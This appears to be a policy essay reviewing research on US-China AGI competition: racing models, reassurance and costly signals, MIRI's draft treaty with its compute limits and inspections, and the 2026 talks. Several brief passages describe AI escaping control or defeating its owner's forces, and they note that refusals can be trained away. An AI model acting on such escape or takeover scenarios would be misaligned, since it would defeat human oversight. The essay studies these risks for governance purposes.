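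Countries that can change course can also each threaten to accelerate permanently if the other accelerates once. This threat can sustain restraint when AGI is unlikely to arrive in any given round and both countries do better in the meantime if both are careful than if both accelerate. But a country can't carry out the threat if it doesn't detect that the other has accelerated.

*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) starts with a harsher game between the United States and China, in which cooperation would produce the most economic growth but the dominant outcome is mutual sabotage. Root then adds powerful new weapons, repeated play and the possibility of pre-emptive strikes, and finds that each makes the competition worse. In the other RAND model, by contrast, repeated play can support restraint. Root does find possible conditions for cooperation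 when he includes dangers that accumulate for everyone, such as misuse, misaligned AI and proliferation.

In both models, cooperation can be worthwhile if the shared danger is large enough, but neither model can show how large the danger is. Abraham and colleagues also assume that both countries have the same information and see the same risks and benefits, which is optimistic because the two governments struggle to observe each other's work.

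### Whether racing defeats itself

Katzke and Futerman argue against racing from its supporters' own assumptions. They accept that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and that states understand this and put their survival first, but they argue that each assumption makes the race more dangerous.

If rivals understand what they are about to lose, they have a reason to attack the leading project. They would have no such reason if they didn't grasp the importance of superintelligence, but then the leader would have no need to race them. The leader could try to hide the project, but this would be difficult at the scale required. Or its rivals might hold back because they thought they could still win, but this would require a close race, with no time to spare for safety.

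Aschenbrenner wants the United States to have a lead long enough to spend some of it on safety, but a lead that long might convince China that it had lost and had to act. A closer race would give China more hope of catching up, but it would leave the United States less time to work on safety. His plan works best if Chinese leaders don't expect superintelligence to be decisive, or if nuclear weapons deter them from attacking.

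A decisive advantage also makes loss of control more dangerous, because an AI that could defeat any army could defeat its owner's army too. Katzke and Futerman think an advantage this large would probably require very rapid progress, and control methods that worked on one generation of AI might fail on the next.

Their third danger is that the winner's own political system might not survive. If the United States won, whoever controlled the AI would have as great an advantage over American courts, Congress and police as over foreign armies. Americans who want to protect democracy have good reason to worry about this. But the danger may do little to restrain leaders who expect to hold that power themselves, and it gives a ruling party that already faces few checks little reason not to race.

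Given these dangers, Katzke and Futerman describe the race as a trust dilemma, in which each state prefers to hold back if it believes the other will. Their payoff table is misprinted. It gives the lone racer 0 and the state left behind 2, which would make holding back the best choice whatever the rival did. Their argument only works if those two figures are swapped. Each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race, so with the corrected figures a state should hold back if it thinks there is more than an 11% chance that its rival will. Even weak verification might therefore be enough to persuade it.

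Katzke and Futerman get 11% only because they treat defeat as only slightly worse than a race. If defeat were worth −50, the state would need to be about 86% confident in its rival. Aschenbrenner would presumably choose a number like that, because he thinks an authoritarian victory could be permanent. Katzke and Futerman would answer that a race is likely to end in war or loss of control, so the two outcomes are almost equally bad.

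They admit that a frightened state might race anyway. In their example, the United States sees a 10% chance of losing control if it builds a superintelligence, and a 20% chance that China will build one if it doesn't. If it considers a Chinese superintelligence as bad as loss of control, it will go ahead. An agreement that lowered the chance of China building one below 10% would reverse the decision, even if the technology became no safer.

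Mateusz considers what would happen if neither country gained a decisive advantage. The United States might win the race and still be unable to impose its will on China without terrible losses. Or both countries might make steady progress and end up in a standoff like the Cold War, with more destructive weapons and AI systems involved in decisions about nuclear forces. In either case, both would have taken the risks of racing without gaining the advantage they sought. This possibility is a reason to spend on defences that would be useful whoever led, and Frelinger and Mueller accordingly recommend that the United States develop counters to an adversary's AI-enabled military capabilities as they evolve.

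## How the leading state could reassure its rivals

A government has the strongest reason to attack a rival's AI project if it expects the rival to destroy the government's own country later. The leading state can protect itself by making its rivals less likely to expect this. Patell and Guest call this strategy restraint. The leading state decides not to threaten other countries' survival, even if it gains AI powerful enough to do so easily, and tries to convince them of this before they act.

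One proposal for restraint focuses on the United States, which it describes as having some chance of getting AI that confers a decisive strategic advantage well before anyone else. The United States could keep its lead and go on competing with China for trade and influence. It would give up only "trampling", which means using that advantage to threaten another country's existence. Keeping the two countries' AI level, or never building superintelligence, might also calm rivals, but the proposal doesn't count these policies as restraint because they would prevent the advantage from arising.

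### Why a sincere promise may fail

Even if an American president sincerely promised never to use AI to overthrow the Chinese government, Chinese leaders would have good reasons to doubt the promise.

One obstacle to reassurance is the commitment problem, since China might be unable to punish a far stronger America for breaking its promise. A financial penalty doesn't easily solve this, because forfeiting $100 billion would hurt America today but might be trivial once AI had multiplied its economy.

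The government's intentions might also change. Voters could elect a more aggressive president, or the same president could become more ambitious as domination became possible. No official has ever held that much power, so even a long record of caution is a poor guide to what someone would do with it.

Patell and Guest show the effect of changing intentions in a simple model. A rival attacks, even if it believes that the leader is sincere today, when:

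*p* > *c* / *V*

The rival attacks if *pV* is greater than *c*, where *p* is the chance that the leader turns aggressive before it gains a decisive advantage, *V* is what the rival would lose if the leader overpowered it, and *c* is what the rival would lose in a preventive war. If *c* is 20 and *V* is 100, the rival attacks once *p* is above 20%. If each four-year US presidential term carried a 10% chance of a lasting turn to aggression, the risk would be 19% over two terms and 27% over three. A sincere president could then reassure China about an advantage eight years away, but not one twelve years away.

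### Making a promise costly

An aggressive government would make the same promises as a restrained one, so a government's promises alone are weak evidence of its intentions. A costly signal carries an expense or penalty that reveals a government's intentions or changes its incentives. Patell and Guest take four kinds of costly signal from the political scientist Kai Quek.

| Signal | When the leader pays | AI example |
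|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Later, if it breaks its promise | The president publicly pledges to use AI only in ways that respect other states' sovereignty |
| Sunk cost | Now, whatever it does later | The government pays for a large research project on making AI obey such a rule |
| Instalment cost | Later, whatever it does | The government commits itself to funding that research every year |
| Reducible cost | Now, but it recovers the cost by keeping its promise | The government hands valuable AI chips to a third country, which returns them if it behaves |

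Sunk costs are a poor way for the leader to reassure China. Suppose the leader would lose 20 in a preventive war, and domination would be worth 50 to an aggressive government and nothing to a restrained one. A restrained government would give up as much as 20 to avoid the war, but an aggressive one would give up as much as 70, because peace would also give it the chance to dominate. The aggressive government would match any sacrifice the restrained one was willing to make, so China would learn nothing from it. Instalment costs fail for the same reason.

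Tying hands can work even if China never learns which kind of government it faces, because even an aggressive government would keep the pledge if the penalty for breaking it were greater than 50. But the penalty is unlikely to be that high. American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary, especially if the United States gained from it, and other countries could do little to a state that no longer needed them. Patell and Guest think some penalty would remain, since ruling a hostile world might be worse than growing rich in a peaceful one, but they doubt it would be enough by itself.

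A reducible cost has to be just as large, but the penalty wouldn't depend on anyone's anger, because the leader would lose something material.

### Removing the option of attack

The United States could instead try to make trampling impossible, which Patell and Guest call a foreclosure guarantee. For example, American developers might build AI that couldn't design a weapon to disable China's nuclear forces, or AI that could design one but would refuse, whoever gave the order. If Chinese leaders were certain the guarantee would hold, they would have no reason to fear trampling.

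Rivals would have trouble becoming certain that the leading state's AI systems would refuse to be used against them. Developers can't yet make models refuse reliably, and anyone with a model's weights can cheaply train the refusals away. If the United States led, China would have to check the American systems it knew about, make sure that nobody had altered them since, and rule out secret ones. Ruling out secret systems might require tracking large amounts of computing power across the United States.

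Even an AI that refused to design weapons could invent a better sensor, which human engineers could then put into a weapon. A guarantee broad enough to prevent this would also block much useful science.

The guarantee would also have to last after the AI is replaced. Since AI helps to build its successors, each system would have to refuse to help build a new one without the same guarantee. This conflicts with a common aim of safety research, to let people correct an AI's goals if they turn out to be wrong. Someone could also use the same technique to lock in malicious principles. A guarantee strong enough to satisfy China might therefore make the AI more dangerous to everyone.

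### Measures available now

In November 2024 the leaders of the United States and China agreed that humans, not AI, should make decisions about using nuclear weapons. RAND's *Incentives for U.S.-China Conflict, Competition, and Cooperation* (2025) calls the agreement modest but suggests that it could be a basis for talks about restraint in advanced AI.

Such promises are easy to make. In the simplest version of Root's game, where mutual sabotage is the dominant outcome, a promise with no penalty for breaking it would change nothing. Regular talks are still useful because they let each new administration renew the promise and let American officials find out whether anyone in Beijing believes it. Beijing will also notice what else Washington is preparing. CNAS, for example, recommends putting AGI on the agenda of talks with China, but it also recommends Stokes's preparations for intervention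 and theft.

Developers could write respect for sovereignty into their model specifications, the documents that set out how they want an AI to behave. The United States has already pledged in the UN Charter to respect other countries' sovereignty, and it repeated that pledge to China in the Shanghai Communiqué of 1972. Officials might evade the rule or use a secret model without it, so Patell and Guest also suggest a public process for changing a specification, and audits whenever the government removes a safeguard. These steps might at least give China some warning that American policy was changing.

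Congress could make a surprise attack harder for a president to order alone. Presidents have claimed the power to order limited strikes without congressional approval, as in Libya in 2011 and Syria in 2018. Patell and Guest propose a law requiring consultation before the United States uses force against a foreign state, but they warn that its wording matters. A 2014 bill would have covered combat operations that involved members of the armed forces and lasted more than a week, so it might not have applied to an attack by AI-enabled weapons, which could involve no soldiers and be over within an hour.

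Secret operations are another gap in congressional oversight. In some circumstances a president can tell only eight members of Congress about a covert action, or can tell Congress afterwards. Lawmakers could require the president to report covert actions to more committees by a fixed deadline. They could also stop the Pentagon from limiting what it reports about its most secret AI weapons.

These reforms would reassure China only to the extent that Chinese leaders thought Congress would oppose a president who was about to win permanent dominance. New rules for AI weapons might even alarm them, by suggesting that the United States expected to have such weapons soon.

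The government would also need to know what its own companies were doing. RAND's *Can AGI Rivals Hold Back?* models a different kind of restraint, in which both countries hold back AGI development, but one of its findings applies here too. A state that can't monitor its own AI industry can't prove anything about that industry to a rival. The study recommends registers of computing power, licences, facility audits and incident reports, which it treats as part of national security as well as regulation.

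### Escrow, locked weapons and automatic penalties

The stronger mechanisms would require new technology or a large sacrifice of sovereignty. Patell and Guest think the United States is very unlikely to accept them today, and they aren't sure it should.

In an escrow arrangement, a third party holds something valuable and keeps it if the owner breaks a promise. If the deposit has a return date, an aggressive government could wait to get it back and attack the next day. AI chips might solve this problem because their owner can use them without ever getting them back. The United States could house a large number of them in a country it didn't control and use them over the internet for as long as it liked. If it then tried to overpower a rival, the host could seize or destroy them.

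The deposit would have to be worth at least as much as domination, but AI might make chips so plentiful that losing them would hardly matter. Patell and Guest suggest increasing the deposit as the economy grows, or choosing something that AI couldn't make more abundant, such as prized historical artefacts. A very powerful America might also take the deposit back by force. To succeed, it would have to attack the host and the rival at the same time, before the host could destroy the deposit.

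Another idea, dating from the engineer Eric Drexler's work in the 1980s, is to build weapons that can fire only in response to an attack. Such a weapon would have to detect an attack without being fooled. American officers might feed it false data to unlock it, or Chinese hackers might keep it locked while their own forces attacked. A simpler lock would depend on location, for example by disabling a missile that entered Chinese airspace. The locks that already prevent unauthorised use of nuclear weapons are a partial precedent, but they restrain individual officers, while the new locks would have to restrain the whole government.

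Locked weapons would reassure China only if they made up a large part of the American arsenal. Even a purely defensive weapon can threaten a rival, because a missile shield good enough to stop China's retaliation would make an American first strike safer. The United States could offer to share the shield. President Reagan offered to share his planned missile defences with Mikhail Gorbachev at Reykjavik in 1986, but Gorbachev didn't believe him and said the Americans wouldn't even share dairy equipment.

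The United States could also set up an automatic penalty that would take effect if it attacked, such as a switch that cuts the power to its military data centres. Patell and Guest compare this to the "snapback" in the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, under which UN sanctions would return unless the Security Council voted to stop them. Britain, France and Germany triggered the snapback in 2025, but Russia and China refused to recognise the result. A physical switch would work without other states' recognition. However, a false alarm could cripple American defences during a crisis, which would give an enemy a reason to cause one.

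### Whether partial reassurance is enough

Patell and Guest concede that their measures probably couldn't completely reassure China if it were certain that the United States would gain a decisive advantage and wanted to use it to trample on China's interests. But they think real governments will be much less certain, so a modest improvement in trust might be enough to prevent a war.

We can test this claim using the earlier assumption that a rival attacks if it sees more than a 20% chance of being trampled. That chance is the probability that the leader gains a decisive advantage, multiplied by the probability that it would then use that advantage to threaten the rival's survival.

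Suppose China puts the first probability at 30% and the second at 80%. The danger is 24%, so China attacks. If public pledges and new laws lowered the second probability to 60%, the danger would fall to 18%, and China would wait. Partial reassurance would prevent a war even though China would still think the United States was more likely than not to be aggressive.

Suppose that AI has advanced and China puts the chance of a decisive American advantage at 90%. The same pledges and laws would lower the danger only from 72% to 54%. To prevent an attack, the United States would have to persuade China that the chance of American aggression was below about 22%. The claim is therefore convincing while superintelligence looks distant or its military value is in doubt, but much weaker as the leader approaches success. Progress in an American laboratory could undo years of reassurance, even if the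 United States had become no more aggressive.

Reassurance could also backfire. If elaborate American promises convinced China that Washington expected to gain a decisive advantage, China might raise its estimate of the chance of the US gaining one from 30% to 50%. The danger would then be 30%, higher than before, even though the promises had worked. Patell and Guest discuss this risk for new rules on secret weapons. They think the benefits probably outweigh it, because such rules are only weak evidence that a decisive advantage is coming.

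A rival that expects to catch up needs reassurance for a shorter time. If China thought an American advantage would last two years, the United States would have to make its promise believable only for those two years, which might fall within one presidency.

### Resilience as an alternative

Mazarr would start with a different promise, a formal commitment by each country not to attack the other's AI development. The United States would also use its new AI capabilities cautiously, to avoid looking as if it wanted to subjugate anyone. He admits that the two countries trust each other too little for promises to be enough. His programme, Resilient Equilibrium, adds better intelligence about foreign AI and enough investment to keep the United States from falling decisively behind. Its main element is resilience, which *Toward a Grand Strategy for AI Resilience* (RAND, 2026) defines as the ability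 to withstand shocks, adapt and recover.

Some of this resilience would protect data centres from attack, and the rest would help society cope with disruption. For example, the government would strengthen cybersecurity, protect power supplies and prepare the population for emergencies. Mazarr also wants each country to keep the ability to retaliate after an attack on its AI, so that neither could expect to gain by striking first.

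The programme depends on his forecast that superintelligence will arrive in many small steps, and faster in some fields than in others. He doubts that even a very intelligent AI would bring proportionate gains in biology or strategic decisions, because cause and effect in those areas are too complex. Like Fearon, he expects new discoveries to take time to apply. On this view, neither country would suddenly be able to dominate the other. The larger danger would be a growing number of separate threats, such as a terrorist's engineered pathogen or a model that escaped control, and bombing a rival's data centres would do little against most of these threats.

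Mazarr's programme would offer much less protection if most of the change came in the last few months of takeoff. He accepts that a single, profound threshold could make leaders fear strategic defeat, but he thinks they will probably see that progress is gradual.

His suggestion to protect AI sites by hiding and dispersing them also conflicts with reassurance, because a foreclosure guarantee would require China to be confident that no hidden sites existed. The United States could avoid some of this conflict by dispersing and strengthening its data centres without hiding them.

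Frelinger and Mueller's AGI Rideout strategy relies even less on promises. In *AGI Rideout* (2026), a RAND podcast interview, Mueller compares the AI race to shooting the rapids, where surviving is a large part of the task. He thinks governments have limited influence over how fast AI advances, so the strategy doesn't depend on slowing it down.

The name comes from nuclear strategy. A country whose forces could survive an attack didn't have to launch them at the first warning. In the 1950s many people feared that a surprise attack could disarm one of the superpowers, but by the late 1960s both had forces that were much harder to destroy, and crises became less intense. Frelinger calls time "an asset" because leaders who can survive a mistake don't have to make an all-or-nothing decision at once. Similarly, if American AI could survive sabotage and American forces had counters to new Chinese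 weapons, a president could respond to an alarming intelligence report by investigating it.

Rideout would make the United States less likely to panic but would do little to reduce China's fear of domination. It might increase that fear, since a leader that can survive any attack has less reason to be cautious. The nuclear standoff became calmer because both sides' forces could survive a first strike. For the AI rivalry to become calmer in the same way, China would need to become resilient too, and the United States would have to tolerate that.

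### Whether restraint concedes too much

Critics might object that restraint benefits an adversary without getting anything in return. This objection will appeal most to people who share Aschenbrenner's view of the stakes. In the section of *Situational Awareness* titled "The Free World Must Prevail", he warns that authoritarian states could use superintelligence for world conquest and total control at home.

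Patell and Guest reply that restraint is meant to benefit the United States. A preventive war with China would do America great harm even if it won, so it makes sense to give up the ability to overpower China if keeping it isn't worth the added risk of war. They point out that during the Cold War the United States sometimes designed its nuclear forces for stability, even though this reduced its ability to win a nuclear war. Restraint is also compatible with the long lead that Aschenbrenner wants, although a bigger lead would make American promises harder to believe.

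This reply is convincing for pledges, talks and congressional oversight, which would require little sacrifice from the United States. It is less convincing for locked weapons or chips held abroad, which could weaken the country in a war it hadn't started. For example, a president might renounce any attempt to overthrow the Chinese government but still want to defend Taiwan, and many of the same weapons would be useful for both.

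Patell and Guest also worry that once the United States had a reliable way to bind itself, rivals might try to force other promises out of it. Beijing could ask for one about Taiwan, and if the United States refused, Beijing might doubt the promise it already had.

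## Agreements to slow or halt development

A leading state's promise of restraint may calm its rivals, but it can't stop them from building superintelligence themselves. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) suggests that if the United States halted its own work, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in about six months. If China halted too, some other country would probably reach the same point a couple of years later. An agreement could prevent a takeoff only if it covered every country able to train advanced AI.

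### What an agreement would need

An agreement to slow or halt development would have to limit some activity that leads to superintelligence, such as training very large models. Members would need a way to verify compliance, because a government that suspects its rivals of cheating has a strong reason to cheat too. They would also need a way to stop a violator before it built superintelligence. Both the leading state and the states behind it would need a reason to join and stay.

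An agreement to halt development can fail if it lacks a clear limit, inspections, or penalties that take effect in time. The 1972 Biological Weapons Convention set a clear limit but provided for no inspections, and the Soviet Union secretly expanded its programme. Sanctions that take a year to have an effect would not stop a violator that needs only a month to build superintelligence.

An agreement to slow or halt development would protect a lagging state from a rival's superintelligence, though that state might have to accept second place for as long as the agreement lasted. The leading state would give up its best chance of dominating everyone else. It might still join if it feared losing control of its own systems or thought its lead was about to disappear.

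Scher and colleagues, who work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), admit that the United States would lose its technological lead under their proposal. They think even a 10% chance of human extinction would justify this, since governments impose strict rules on nuclear power to prevent far smaller risks. This argument won't persuade an official who expects developers to keep control of their systems. In game models of the race, cooperation likewise depends on how large a danger both sides see.

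Barnett and Scher try to get round this disagreement by separating the ability to halt AI development from the decision to do it. They call this ability an "Off Switch": the technology, laws and institutions governments would need to stop dangerous work whenever they chose. Governments that disagree about the danger could still build it together. But much of the political difficulty lies in building it, because a state has to let foreigners count its chips and visit its data centres long before anyone decides to halt.

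### MIRI's draft agreement

Scher and colleagues published the full text of a draft treaty in November 2025. They define superintelligence as AI capable of planning and carrying out the destruction of humanity. The draft treats any unauthorised training above its limits as an attempt to build such a system, so inspectors wouldn't have to prove that anyone was building one.

The limits apply to the number of operations that a developer uses in training.

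| Training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10^22 operations | Developers need no approval |
| 10^22 to 10^24 operations | Developers need approval and must accept monitoring |
| Above 10^24 operations | Members must prevent it |
| More than 10^23 operations of further training on an existing model | Members must prevent it |

Scher and colleagues would rather limit what a model can do, but nobody can reliably predict that before training it, so they limit the computation used in training instead. They chose 10^24 operations because they don't expect models of that size to be dangerous with current algorithms. The limit is strict. DeepSeek-V3, a leading Chinese model, took about 3 × 10^24 operations, and by mid-2025 between 50 and 100 models had exceeded 10^24. People could keep using those models but couldn't improve them much.

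A company that wanted to train a medium-sized model would first submit its code, its data and an estimate of how many computing operations the training would need. American and Chinese inspectors would then visit the site, and inspectors from either country could refuse permission. The company could use only methods on an approved list. A technical body could pause the training if the model developed worrying abilities, and could make exceptions for uses it considered safe, such as medical technology and self-driving cars.

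Within 120 days of the agreement taking effect, each member would have to find and register every group of connected chips with more computing power than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025. Three standard eight-chip servers in one building would exceed the limit, so the rule would cover many universities and small firms. Big data centres could stay where they are, but owners of small groups of chips might have to move them into larger sites and use them remotely.

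Inspectors would use cameras and measurements of power and network traffic to check what the chips were doing. Training a model requires chips to exchange far more data than running one does, so connecting them with slow cables could prevent a data centre from training a new model while still letting it answer customers' questions. If inspectors couldn't tell what a group of chips was doing, the owner would have to switch them off. Members would also track new chips from the factory to the data centre, which would be possible because so few companies are involved.

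The draft also restricts research that would make general AI more capable or help people evade the inspectors. Scher and colleagues say restricting research is normally a bad idea, but think limits on training would fail without such restrictions. They estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for this research. Governments would interview them, protect whistleblowers and gather intelligence.

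An Executive Council would govern the agreement. Its initial members would be the United States and China, each with a veto. This reflects their power over AI but also means the council could never act against either of them.

If a country broke the rules, the others would start with diplomacy, sanctions and measures such as visa bans. The draft also includes a process for settling disputes without unnecessary escalation. Under Article XII, members could take "protective actions" to stop a project that continued anyway, with force as a last resort. Gathering chips into known places would make them easier to disable, and Scher and colleagues see this as an advantage because it strengthens deterrence.

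The draft still relies on MAIM's threat to destroy a dangerous project. Abecassis, who co-wrote the draft, had criticised MAIM because states would need inspections before they could make accurate threats. The draft avoids this problem by having states accept inspections first and agree beforehand on what counts as a violation.

Barnett and Scher rate the risk of war as low under a halt and high under MAIM. The low rating seems right while everyone complies, because inspections would remove much of the fear that causes a race. It seems too optimistic if a nuclear power breaks the agreement, since members who attacked to enforce it would face the same dangers as any other attacker. Putting all the chips in known places is also risky, because a state with a secret project could disable its rivals' sites before they could respond.

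### Hidden sites and better algorithms

Like Koopmanschap and Barten, Scher and colleagues think inspectors would probably find a site with 10,000 H100-equivalents but might well miss much smaller ones. The table applies Scher and colleagues' optimistic assumption about training speed, roughly 10^15 useful operations per second per chip, to sites of different sizes.

| Hidden chips (H100-equivalents) | Time to reach 10^24 operations | Operations in a year |
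|---|---|---|
| 16 | 2 years | 5 × 10^23 |
| 100 | 4 months | 3 × 10^24 |
| 1,000 | 12 days | 3 × 10^25 |
| 10,000 | 28 hours | 3 × 10^26 |

A site with 1,000 chips could break the limit in under two weeks, and inspectors might never find it. But the limit is low enough that a small violation would probably do little harm, at least at first. DeepSeek-R1 was not superintelligent, and in a year the site could do only about eight times as much training as R1 required.

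Better algorithms would reduce this safety margin. Scher and colleagues cite a threefold yearly gain in efficiency. After four years at that rate, 1,000 hidden chips could do as much as 81,000 can today, and the 16 chips that anyone may keep unregistered could do as much as about 1,300. To preserve the original margin, the members would have to lower the registration limit from 16 chips to about a fifth of one, which would bring ordinary computers under the treaty.

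The best argument for restricting research is that better algorithms let hidden chips do more. If the restrictions slowed algorithmic progress to 20% a year, 1,000 hidden chips could, after four years, do the work of only about 2,100 chips running the original algorithms. But the agreement might have to last for decades, and after twenty years the same chips could do the work of about 38,000. Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computing power needed for a given level of performance by a factor of about seven in a single step, according to an estimate that Scher and colleagues cite.

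Research is much harder to inspect than chips, because a good idea may fit on a few pages. Suppose a secret project employs 200 people, and each has an independent 1% chance of reporting it in a given year. The chance that at least one reports it is about 87%. But if the government chooses loyal staff and threatens their families, each person's chance might be only 0.1%, and the chance of any report that year would be about 18%. The Soviet biological weapons programme stayed largely hidden for years, although it employed thousands of people.

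The draft agreement would let members keep running existing models, which already do a growing share of developers' research. A developer could use a permitted model to look for better algorithms, and an inspector might not be able to distinguish this from ordinary programming. Scher and colleagues accept that once AI can automate much of its own development, governments will have to control how people use models as well as how they train them, which would be more intrusive. They wanted states to halt development before then, so their draft becomes less adequate the longer states wait.

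### States that leave or never join

A member could also break the agreement openly. The draft lets countries keep their chips because they are useful, but this shortens the time a breakout would take. On the same assumption about speed, a country that withdrew with a million H100-equivalents and could link them all would complete a run of 10^27 operations in about twelve days, when trade sanctions would hardly have started.

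Scher and colleagues think a violator might need a decade or more to rebuild if members had destroyed their chips and chip factories. They rejected this option because people would lose the benefits of existing AI. The Executive Council could instead limit how many chips factories make each year, which would keep breakout times from getting even shorter. But if a large country already has chips, the other members would need to have their response ready before it withdraws. They might disable its chips with remote switches, if engineers can make switches that a government can't remove.

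Members of the agreement would normally refuse to sell AI chips, or the equipment to make them, to countries that never joined, but would normally approve chip sales to one another. This gives smaller countries a good reason to join, and China too, since the United States now restricts the chips that Chinese companies can buy. The United States would have to reverse that policy, although it could still veto sales of chipmaking machines.

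These incentives are weakest for a country that can make its own chips and has nuclear weapons to deter an attack. China comes closest, which is one reason the draft has to include it from the start. Russia's refusal to join would be less dangerous to everyone else because it has few advanced chips and little prospect of making them soon, though the danger would gradually grow as algorithms improved.

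The agreement would also have to cover Taiwan's chip factories, but China doesn't accept that Taiwan is a state. Scher and colleagues suggest copying the arrangement for nuclear inspections in Taiwan. Taiwan isn't a party to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, but it says it considers itself bound by the treaty's principles and admits international inspectors under an agreement with the United States.

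### The Baruch Plan and the nuclear treaties

Governments tried to ban a decisive technology once before, when only one country had it. In June 1946 the American financier Bernard Baruch presented a plan to the United Nations under which an international authority would own or control every dangerous nuclear activity, from mining uranium to running reactors. The authority would inspect all countries, and no Security Council member could use a veto to protect a violator. The United States would give up its bombs only after the system was working.

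The Soviet Union proposed the reverse order, in which states would ban nuclear weapons and destroy those they had before setting up controls. In December the UN's atomic energy commission approved the American plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the Security Council did not adopt it.

Each side proposed an order of steps that would have left the other exposed. Under Baruch's plan, the Soviet Union would have opened its territory and stopped its own programme while the United States still had bombs. Under the Soviet plan, the United States would have disarmed without knowing whether the Soviet Union was secretly building a bomb. Neither government trusted the other enough to go first. Stalin had also ordered a crash programme by then, and may not have accepted any plan that stopped it.

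MIRI's draft handles the order of steps better, because all members would register their chips and stop large training runs on the same schedule. But the United States would still have better models, the knowledge of how it built them, and more chips, so China might see the agreement as a way to make the American lead permanent. China would be in roughly the same position as the Soviet Union in 1946, though China is much closer to the leader and already has nuclear weapons.

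Scher and colleagues' draft also differs from Baruch's plan in giving both powers a veto. Baruch wanted to make punishment certain, but the Soviet Union wouldn't accept a system in which a majority friendly to Washington could punish it. The vetoes make the agreement easier to join but harder to enforce against either power. In practice, each power would comply mainly because it expected the other to resume work, or to attack, if it cheated.

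The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which took effect in 1970, shows that many countries will give up a powerful weapon. It has 191 parties, and international inspectors monitor more than 700 nuclear facilities with about 1,400 cameras and 23,000 seals. The non-nuclear members received help with civilian nuclear power and a promise that the nuclear states would pursue disarmament. Many also had a powerful ally to protect them, or no realistic prospect of building a bomb. However, India, Pakistan and Israel stayed out and built bombs, and North Korea built one after announcing its withdrawal. This record is too poor for superintelligence, because the world has coped with four more nuclear states but might not cope with even one uncontrolled superintelligence.

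Nuclear agreements between Washington and Moscow were easier to keep than an agreement on AI would be, because small violations mattered less. START I, signed in 1991, limited each side to 6,000 warheads under its counting rules, so a state that hid fifty would have gained almost nothing. The governments also chose limits they could check. In 1963 they banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and underwater but still allowed them underground, partly because underground tests were harder to detect. A similar approach to AI would limit the largest data centres first and leave small sites for later, even if some dangerous work continued there.

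### States that cannot lead the race

Most governments have no realistic chance of building superintelligence first. If the United States builds it, they face many of the same dangers as China, without China's ability to retaliate. In *How Middle Powers May Prevent the Development of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), Alex Amadori and colleagues propose that these countries start an agreement without waiting for the two superpowers. Members would restrict dangerous AI research at home and put economic pressure on countries that continued it. The pressure would grow as more countries joined, until even a superpower might prefer to join.

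The proposal starts with middle powers, whereas MIRI's draft gives the United States and China control. Under that draft, the Executive Council could invite other countries to its discussions, but they would have no vote unless it made them full members. A middle power might reasonably worry that the United States and China would agree to divide the benefits of AI between themselves. It would have more influence over the terms if it negotiated as part of a group.

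The group's strongest leverage is over chips. It could include the Netherlands, home of ASML; South Korea, whose companies make much of the specialised memory; and Japan, which supplies important materials and equipment. Countries other than the United States and China also produce more than half of the world's economic output, so losing access to their markets would hurt any company.

An embargo would slow the leaders without stopping them, because they would keep the chips they have. Suppose their computing power doubles every year while algorithms become three times as efficient, so their effective computing power grows sixfold a year. If an embargo kept them from adding any chips, it would grow only threefold a year, and a thousandfold increase would take 6.3 years instead of 3.9. The delay might be longer if a shortage of chips also slowed research on algorithms.

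A general embargo could also do more damage to the United States, the leading state, than to China, its main rival. The United States relies on chips that TSMC makes with ASML's most advanced machines, while China has never been able to buy those machines and is building its own supply chain. American leaders would probably see the embargo as help for China.

Many of the countries with the most leverage depend on American protection. Japan, South Korea and the Netherlands are American allies, and Taiwan needs American support against China. The United States could threaten to withdraw that protection or impose tariffs. Each country would also prefer to leave the embargo to the others, since it would benefit from a halt whether or not it joined. If the Netherlands acted alone, it could lose a large part of its most valuable industry and delay superintelligence by only a year or two.

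I think middle powers are more likely to help an agreement succeed than to force one on an unwilling superpower. They could track chips that pass through their territory, require inspections at data centres they host, or hold valuable deposits that a superpower would lose if it broke its promises. They could also agree in advance not to host AI companies trying to escape limits elsewhere. Their leverage would be greatest if one superpower already wanted a halt and needed help persuading the other.

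### The US-China talks of 2026

American and Chinese officials held a first round of talks on AI in September 2026, during trade consultations, according to China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Chinese Vice-Premier He Lifeng led the two teams. When President Trump hosted Xi Jinping in Washington a few days later, the governments agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. They also agreed to hold another exchange on AI's risks and benefits by November, according to the White House account in *US, China agree on AI incident channel* (2026).

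CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that, according to the White House, the two leaders agreed to use "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". Chinese accounts still refer to artificial intelligence. The Trump administration applies its term, often shortened to SI, to AI in general, including systems that armies already use. Despite its name, the administration's "Super Intelligence Dialogue" is therefore not necessarily about AI that greatly exceeds human ability.

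Bessent gave the fullest American account of the talks on 10 November, in a speech in New York. He said the dialogue should guard against shared risks and prevent misunderstandings. He expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement in charge. According to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), he also warned that the two countries' interests would not always coincide. He didn't propose limits on how far or how fast either country could develop AI.

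Two days later a China Daily editorial, *中美在人工智能领域的对话与合作有利于管控风险* (2026), accused Washington of contradicting itself by promoting cooperation on AI while restricting technology exports to China. The complaint is partly a bargaining position, but the restrictions are a real obstacle to cooperation. Washington limits chip exports to stay ahead, and Beijing has little reason to help it do so.

EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) points out that public statements about the incident channel also didn't explain who would staff it or what would happen after an alert. If an American model broke into a Chinese hospital's computers, for example, a quick warning might persuade Beijing that this was an accident. But the official who received the warning would need to know whom to tell, and whether to expect technical help or only an explanation.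 A government might also delay a warning that would embarrass one of its companies.

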